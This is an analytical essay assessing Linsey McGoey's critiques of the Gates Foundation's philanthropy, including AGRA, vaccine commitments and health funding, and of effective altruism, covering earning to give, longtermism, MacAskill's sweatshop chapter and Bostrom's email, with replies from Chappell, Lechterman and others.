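In *The philanthropic state*, McGoey (2014) argues that new philanthropic schemes have drawn more government money towards the private sector, and that governments may be the most powerful philanthropists of all. Her three cases are grants to companies, impact investing (investing for both social benefit and financial return) and advance market commitments. Her argument differs from those on both sides of the debate, which tend to treat private giving as a substitute for public spending.

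An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that may not exist yet. Drug companies have little reason to develop vaccines for people who cannot pay, so donors guarantee a price. A company collects the money only if it supplies a vaccine that works. The first large scheme, in 2009, covered vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Five governments promised $1.45 billion of the $1.5 billion total, and the Gates Foundation promised the other $50 million.

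These figures support McGoey's description, but they do not show that the arrangement was bad. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped develop the idea, and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. Critics reply that the companies already had vaccines close to market and that donors overpaid. The scheme's value therefore depends on how soon and at what price the companies would have supplied poor countries without it.

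Taxpayers also help pay for ordinary gifts. If an American donor who pays tax at 37% gives away $100 and deducts it from taxable income, the treasury loses $37. If the donor pays 12%, the treasury loses only $12. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review criticises the deduction for amplifying the voices of the wealthy in this way.

This public stake matters to McGoey's argument in *Philanthrocapitalism and the Separation of Powers* (2021). The separation of powers divides authority between institutions so that each can check the others. American charity law has similar safeguards, as McGoey and Thiel explain. Foundations get tax exemptions on condition that they serve the general welfare, and rules against "self-dealing" forbid founders to use their foundations for private gain. Such rules make sense only if private profit and public benefit often conflict. Once lawmakers believe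 that the two naturally align, the rules seem like needless obstacles, and the question of who gains when public money reaches a company seems less urgent. McGoey argues that this belief has already led to new laws and is displacing the idea that democracies need checks on the use of public funds for private enrichment.

McGoey and Thiel use Mark Zuckerberg as their example. He set up a limited liability company for his giving in 2015. Unlike a foundation, the company can invest for profit and does not have to name its recipients. But Zuckerberg gets no tax deduction for putting money into it, so in avoiding the oversight he also gave up the public subsidy. The Mastercard grant fits the argument better because it came from a tax-exempt foundation.

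### The African farming programme

McGoey's book also criticises the foundation's partnership with Monsanto to introduce patented, drought-tolerant maize in sub-Saharan Africa. Monsanto supplied the seed royalty-free, but McGoey feared that farmers would come to depend on expensive seed and that small farms would go bankrupt.

The foundation's main farming programme, the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), now has a longer record. The Gates and Rockefeller foundations launched it in 2006 with $150 million. It promised to double productivity and incomes for tens of millions of farming households, and to halve hunger, by 2020. It has since received well over $1.5 billion, most of it from Gates, according to the food-policy writer Raj Patel in GMWatch's *The rent on the moral high ground*.

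Patel reports that fertiliser use more than doubled in AGRA's 13 focus countries and that farmland expanded by 46%. Yields of staple crops grew by only 1.2% a year, compared with 1.3% in the 12 years before the programme. To double by 2020, yields would have had to grow by about 5% a year.

The number of chronically undernourished people in these countries rose by 58%, from 94.6 million to 149.6 million. But the region's population grows by about 2.7% a year, or roughly 60% over 18 years, so the share of people who are hungry may hardly have changed. The number of undernourished people also rose by a similar proportion across sub-Saharan Africa. AGRA clearly missed its targets and gave its countries no visible advantage over their neighbours, but these totals do not show that it caused the extra hunger.

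On top of AGRA's own budget, African governments have spent nearly $1 billion a year on fertiliser and seed subsidies, by the estimates Patel cites, and in Malawi these took up 60% of the agricultural budget by 2022. Patel argues that the foundation's support persuaded governments to back this kind of farming. That would be a good example of McGoey's claim that private gifts steer much larger public sums. But the foundation cannot be responsible for all the spending, since Malawi began its subsidy programme in 2005, the year before AGRA started.

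An evaluation commissioned by AGRA's donors found that the programme had influenced government policy but had failed to raise incomes and food security. The Gates Foundation then committed another $200 million in 2023. This is stronger evidence for McGoey's point about accountability than the WHO grants are, because the foundation had seen the poor result and nobody outside it could make it change its approach.

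In October 2026 religious leaders published an open letter with 625 signatures asking the Gates Foundation to pay reparations. The UN special rapporteur on the right to food, Sofía Monsalve Suárez, supported them. Timothy Wise reports in Jacobin's *Bill Gates's African Miracle That Wasn't* (2026) that Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, responded by offering a meeting with its staff, which the two sides have tentatively scheduled for 14 December.

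### The health record

The defenders' best evidence is the foundation's work in health. By McGoey and Thiel's own estimate, it has given roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year to global health. It helped start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, with a pledge of $750 million, and Gavi has since helped vaccinate more than a billion children.

McGoey does not deny such gains. She told Robinson that global vaccination rates had improved, but that costs "skyrocketed" as private companies took a share. She also said that better-paid private jobs drained resources from public health systems, and most of the activists and health workers she met in Ghana criticized the foundation for this reason. Their testimony is useful evidence, but comparing staffing and pay in places with and without these projects would be a firmer test.

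Much of the dispute is about credit. In 2016 Gates described a 57% fall in the malaria death rate in sub-Saharan Africa since 2000 as a "miracle". McGoey and Thiel respond with the case of Senegal, which reported over 1.5 million malaria cases in 2006 but only 174,000 three years later, mainly because health workers had begun to report only cases that a laboratory had confirmed. The example shows how a change in reporting can distort health statistics, but it does little to refute Gates's figure, which is an estimate of deaths across a whole region. McGoey and Thiel also accept that malaria control has improved considerably.

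They also point out that the foundation spends about $2 billion a year on health and agriculture, while rich countries' governments give about $130 billion in aid. But government aid also pays for many other things, so the comparison understates the foundation's role in global health.

McGoey also objects to the foundation's priorities. When she wrote, only a few hundred people a year were catching polio, while heart disease and diabetes killed far more people in developing countries. Philanthropy Roundtable answers that eradicating polio would protect everyone born afterwards and free the money that countries now spend on prevention. The number of deaths from a disease is also a poor guide to where money will help most, because some of the diseases that kill the most people are expensive to prevent.

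### Weak evidence and an unclear alternative

Even friendly reviewers wanted more evidence. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *No Such Thing As a Free Gift* praises McGoey's courage but finds source material from the foundation itself "glaringly absent", though it acknowledges that the foundation may have refused her access. Publishers Weekly's *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* calls the book "scathing but overly one-sided", and The New Republic complains that the foundation's achievements get little space. These criticisms weaken McGoey's claims about motives more than her claims about grants, which depend on public records.

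Beth Breeze, a former fundraiser who became Britain's first professor of philanthropic studies, makes a more general defence in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021). She argues that critics generalise from a few American billionaires to all donors, and that their hostility may discourage giving without bringing about the higher taxes the critics want. Rich people can both pay their taxes and give. Her defence works well against blanket suspicion of donors, but less well against McGoey, whose main cases concern the actions of a very large foundation.

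McGoey is less clear about what should replace such foundations. In Jacobin she urges the left to "delegitimize" them, and she mentions the philanthropy scholar Pablo Eisenberg's proposal to cap their endowments at $10 billion to $15 billion. She also favours universal health care and stronger public services. Philanthropy Roundtable objects that she never applies her criticism of philanthropy to the state. Her preference for taxation raises a particular problem for global health, because an American government that taxed Gates more heavily would answer to American voters and might spend little of the money on malaria in Africa.

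A more modest reform would give recipients a say. Haydon (2021) reviewed the academic debate, which covers 186 publications, and the University of St Andrews' *Market-based philanthropy must actively include beneficiaries to be effective* states the practical conclusion in its title. For AGRA, that could mean letting African farmers' organisations help decide whether the programme continues.

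## Why does McGoey oppose effective altruism, and do the objections hold?

McGoey thinks effective altruism gives billionaires a moral justification for their wealth and ignores the economic rules that keep poor countries poor. She made the case in Jacobin in January 2023, in *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*, two months after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of earning to give, taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the pay. He had become the biggest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that MacAskill helped to found. The group had praised him on its podcast but withdrew the endorsement after FTX collapsed. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

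McGoey met the movement's leaders while working at Oxford and at first thought she shared their cause. She still regards many ordinary members as sincere people who wanted to help the poorest and now feel deceived. A year after the article, she was the guest on the podcast Citations Needed (2024). In its episode description, the show calls effective altruism "a deeply reactionary movement", which is close to her own view.

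Philosophers responding to other critics have given the fullest answers to these arguments. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) defends the movement's principles. Theodore Lechterman's *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), written before McGoey's critique, criticizes the movement more sympathetically than she does.

### Billionaires and earning to give

McGoey's main objection is that effective altruism is fundamentally conservative, because its leaders present billionaires as a solution to global poverty rather than one of its causes. In return, she argues, billionaires fund the leaders' research and endorse their books.

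Effective altruism does depend on rich donors. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking, discussing the movement's tensions with the left, said it had always relied on billionaire philanthropy and still did. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) objects that the movement directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year and influences American politics "with little accountability". But McGoey's claim that billionaires cause poverty needs separate evidence, because fortunes come from different sources. She does not trace any donor's fortune to losses suffered by poor people in the article.

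Chappell replies that billionaires exist, whether or not they should, and that it is better for them to spend their money helping people effectively. Someone can encourage them to do so while also campaigning for a more equal economy. If billionaire giving did more harm than good, he argues, then under the movement's own principles, billionaires should give their money to the US Treasury instead. He doubts that many critics believe this.

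This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a billionaire should not try to give well. But Chappell sets aside the question McGoey cares about most, which is how reliance on a few donors might distort the movement's organisations. For example, they might examine wealth taxes less keenly than malaria nets because they depend on billionaires' money.

McGoey is less fair about earning to give. She describes MacAskill's philosophy as urging the world's richest 1% to prey on poor groups as much as they can, provided they later give away the proceeds. Chappell defends only careers that are morally permissible to begin with, so a hitman could not make up for the killings with donations. His example is a cosmetic surgeon who gives away the extra income and does more good than a family doctor would. He cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a life costs about $5,000, so donating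 $50,000 a year saves about ten people annually.

The underlying disagreement is about which careers are permissible. Chappell presumes that nearly all are, whereas McGoey thinks ordinary business in poor countries is often predatory. Bankman-Fried's fraud does not settle this, because stealing from customers is wrong on either view, but it shows the danger of admiring a donor before anyone has checked how he makes his money.

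### Does the movement count only what it can measure?

McGoey also accuses effective altruists of believing that measurable effects, counted in lives saved, are the only rational guide to giving. She traces this belief to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and to Peter Singer, the living philosopher who most influenced the movement.

The description fits much of the movement's work on global health. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not others and compare how many children catch malaria, but they cannot randomly assign countries to different trade rules. Lechterman notes that, as of 2018, all of GiveWell's top-rated charities owed their place largely to randomised trials. He argues that a movement which demands the best evidence will therefore drift towards small projects, even if larger political changes would do more good.

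The charge does not fit longtermism, which McGoey attacks in the same article. Suppose a $100 million project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. On average it saves 8,000 lives, at $12,500 each. If the true chance is one in a billion, the cost rises to $12.5 million a life. No trial can show which figure is right. The better complaint about longtermism is that its supporters may trust numbers that nobody can measure, which is almost the opposite of McGoey's complaint.

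Chappell uses longtermism to show that effective altruists accept uncertain evidence. He would also accept a historical argument, for example that past civil rights campaigns improved society so much that similar campaigns deserve money now. He argues that effective altruists should support the "systemic change" critics want if the evidence as a whole favours it, and that otherwise the critics have no grounds for preferring it.

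The dilemma shows that effective altruist principles do not rule out politics. It is a weaker reply to Lechterman, who objects to effective altruists' habits. People trained to evaluate trials may never gather the evidence that would favour a political campaign, and so may sincerely conclude that the evidence is weak.

### Trade rules and political reform

McGoey writes that many of the effective altruists she met at Oxford talked about ending global poverty but had never heard of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The WTO oversees international trade rules, including those on drug patents, and the IMF lends to governments in financial trouble, usually on conditions. As a journalist and activist, McGoey had covered movements that blamed such rules for keeping medicines and tax revenue from poor countries, so she saw the gap as serious. She adds that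 not knowing about these institutions seemed to make them bolder in their claims about the world economy.

McGoey is recalling people she does not name, so nobody can check her account. It also represents the movement's thinkers poorly. Singer wrote at length about the WTO in his 2002 book *One World*, and Thomas Pogge, a philosopher known for criticising global economic rules, later came to support effective altruism.

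Pogge's work does show why the omission would matter. Lechterman cites Pogge's estimate that unjust features of global institutions cost the world's poor nearly $1 trillion a year. Private donations from rich countries to developing ones came to $64 billion in 2014. A campaign with even a modest chance of changing those features could be worth more than the best charity.

Lechterman gives China's agricultural reforms, which economists credit with lifting 800 million people out of poverty, as an example of how much institutions matter. But the example is less useful to donors, because the Chinese government carried out the reforms and no foreign charity could have bought them. Lechterman also argues that free health services from abroad can weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. This harm is possible but unproven. GiveWell recognised the risk but said it had little sense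 of its size.

His other objection is about power. People who depend on a charity for medicine have no right to it, and donors can move their money when a new ranking comes out. Lechterman points to interviews with 60,000 poor people in 50 countries, who tended to name powerlessness and humiliation, rather than physical hardship, as their chief concerns. This suggests that a count of lives and incomes leaves out something they value, though they may still want a malaria net.

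Lechterman thinks that political advocacy raises problems too. Singer praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers, and estimated a return of 580% in one year. Lechterman answers that the figure would mean little if the government reversed the policy a year later. The campaign also relied on decades of work that donors would never have funded if they had demanded a measured return on each step. And rich foreigners who campaign in poor countries can drown out local people.

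This last point is also a problem for McGoey, because effective altruists who took her advice and put their money into changing trade rules would gain the kind of unelected influence that she criticises in Bill Gates. Lechterman suggests some partial remedies. Donors could run aid programmes as pilots and hand them over to local authorities if residents approve, or pay for poor people's own organisations to campaign. They could also limit themselves to opposing other powerful outsiders, such as tobacco companies.

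### The sweatshop chapter

McGoey's most specific accusation concerns "The Moral Case for Sweatshop Goods", a chapter of MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better* (2015). MacAskill argues against boycotting sweatshop goods because the workers' other options are worse. He writes that among economists of the left and right "there is no question that sweatshops benefit those in poor countries", and quotes Paul Krugman and Jeffrey Sachs in support. McGoey says MacAskill praises sweatshops as an unqualified benefit and relies heavily on Nicholas Kristof's newspaper columns. In her view, he ignores a large body of research from poorer countries on tax avoidance and the IMF's harsh loan terms.

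MacAskill condemns sweatshop conditions. Vandaele (2023), in *How could effective altruists help improve working conditions in low-income countries?*, quotes him as writing that we should feel "outrage and horror" at them. He adds that the right response is to end the extreme poverty that makes people want such jobs. In *Forget 'Fairtrade'*, a December 2015 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, he calls sweatshops "absolutely horrific" but lists scavenging on dumps, prostitution and back-breaking farm work among the alternatives.

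McGoey's objection to his confidence is stronger. Krugman was describing the mainstream view among economists, which is a weaker claim than "no question", and the best experiment came after the book. *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (Blattman and Dercon, 2016) reports a trial with Ethiopians who had applied for factory jobs. The researchers randomly offered some applicants a job and others $300 with business training, and compared both with a group that got neither. Most of those who took factory work soon quit. Serious health problems rose by one percentage point for each month of factory work.

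In the published version, *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, Blattman and Dercon (2018) found that after a year the job offer had made no difference to employment or income, while the grant and training had raised earnings by 33%. But in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2022) found almost no difference between the groups after five years. The grant's benefits had faded, and the harm to health appeared to have been temporary.

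These results count against the idea that a factory job leaves the person who takes it clearly better off, and against the idea that it does lasting damage. They do not test MacAskill's larger argument that low-wage manufacturing helps whole countries grow rich over decades, for which he cites places such as South Korea and Taiwan. The research that McGoey wanted him to read is relevant here, because cheap labour alone did not make those countries rich. Their governments also protected new industries and subsidised exports, policies that WTO rules now restrict in many countries.

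Some of the sharpest criticism of the chapter has appeared on effective altruists' own websites. Allis (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Ethical Consumerism*, published by the movement's New Zealand group, objects that a boycott need not close a factory. The owner might treat workers better, or customers might move to a better employer in the same country. Vandaele, writing on the movement's main forum, complains that MacAskill considers buying from better employers but discusses only Fairtrade. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Effective Altruistism and ethical consumerism*, argues that MacAskill is inconsistent because he says it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and make up for it by donating to animal charities, yet advises people to buy cheap goods and donate the savings. MacAskill could reply that buying cheap clothes benefits garment workers, while buying factory-farmed meat does not benefit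 the animals.

### Strategic ignorance and James Mill

McGoey calls MacAskill's omissions strategic ignorance and compares him to James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, who published a history of India in 1817 without having visited. James Mill then rose to senior posts in the East India Company, which ruled much of the country. McGoey cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that Mill seemed to think staying away made his history more objective.

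To show that MacAskill's ignorance was strategic, McGoey would need evidence that he knew of the contrary research and avoided it, or that he used his ignorance of it to his advantage. She only guesses that other views might have forced him to rethink his philosophy. He may have judged the research irrelevant. Studies of tax avoidance and IMF loans help explain why workers' alternatives to factory work are so bad, but they do not show that those alternatives are better.

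The comparison with Mill is weak for a similar reason. Mill argued openly that a scholar could learn more about India from documents in England than by living there. MacAskill doesn't claim that distance helps, and one of his sources, Kristof, had gone to Cambodia and talked to a woman who wanted a factory job. The comparison works better as a criticism of who decides, because a donor can collect excellent data in a village without ever asking what its residents want. Lechterman says that effective altruists fund only projects that satisfy their own beliefs about value, and that the people affected lack the bargaining power to object.

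### Longtermism and lives in rich countries

McGoey says that longtermism looks harmless but has attracted reactionary conservatives and technology magnates, who have given millions to its leading thinkers. A view can suit rich people and still be true, though her suspicion is understandable, since a donor who worries about the distant future can avoid awkward questions about wages and taxes today. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, Jeff McMahan (2016) had already complained that philosophers' attacks on the movement were as often personal as substantive, and this part of McGoey's article has the same fault.

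Some longtermist work also goes against the interests of technology companies. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that longtermist donors had supported, co-sponsored a California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

Chappell defends longtermism by arguing that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. If a child's death abroad is as bad as one nearby, a death in 200 years is as bad as one tomorrow. Preventing human extinction is a harder case, because people who never exist cannot miss their lives. Chappell answers that we can care more about people who already exist and still think it good for happy people to be born. If enough future lives are at stake, even a weak reason to want them becomes important. Crary fears that such reasoning could justify almost any means. Chappell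 replies that effective altruists can accept moral limits on their actions, as most people do.

McGoey's main evidence that longtermism favours the rich is a sentence from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable foundation, wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries produce and innovate more, so saving them might do more for people in the distant future. He did not claim that rich people matter more in themselves, and he wrote that by ordinary humanitarian standards saving a life in either place was about equally important.

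Beckstead's sentence also does not imply that donors should move their money to rich countries, because "other things being equal" leaves out the cost of saving a life. American regulators will accept costs of roughly $10 million to prevent one death, about 2,000 times GiveWell's figure of $5,000. Even so, McGoey has reason to find the argument troubling. People in poor countries produce less partly because of colonial history and present economic rules, and under Beckstead's reasoning that disadvantage becomes a reason to give their survival less priority.

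McGoey accepts that many effective altruists reject Beckstead's claim, but says that people with the most pro-rich views seem to get the best jobs in the movement. Beckstead's career is one example, but to support the general claim she would need to compare the views of people the movement's organisations hired with those of people they turned down.

### Nick Bostrom's email

McGoey opens the article with a 1996 email by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and whose work helped inspire longtermism. In it he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear the claim. He apologised in January 2023, called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". McGoey objects that he regretted the slur more clearly than the claim about intelligence. Her objection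 has some basis, because in the apology he left the question of genetic differences between groups to others with more expertise. But she goes too far in writing that he appeared to stand by the claim. Oxford's investigation ended in August 2023. According to Bostrom, the university told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

To rebut the email, McGoey cites research on "stereotype threat", the theory that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. In a 1995 experiment, black students at Stanford did as well as white students when the researchers did not present the test as a measure of ability. But the researchers had adjusted the scores for earlier test results, so they did not show that removing the threat closes the whole gap. Later evidence is weaker. In a 2018 study of about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students,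 Paulette Flore and colleagues found that a stereotype about girls and mathematics had no overall effect on girls' scores. McGoey's case against Bostrom does not depend on this research, since she also points out that average IQ scores rise as living conditions improve, which shows how much environment matters.

The email is evidence about one influential person, not about the movement's principles. It was also written more than a decade before effective altruism took shape.

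### The movement after FTX

Effective altruism lost one of its two largest funders when FTX collapsed. The other, Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Chappell reports that Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Crary's claim that the movement has lost its focus on extreme poverty.

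The movement's leading figures have nevertheless turned towards AI. MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the movement spent about $416 million in 2019, of which 44% went to global health and 10% to risks from AI. That estimate predates the AI boom, so it is a poor guide to how the movement divides its spending in 2026.

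In the Jacobin article, McGoey objects to longtermism's supporters and to its attitude to poor countries. She does not discuss AI, so her objections do not show whether she thinks it is dangerous.
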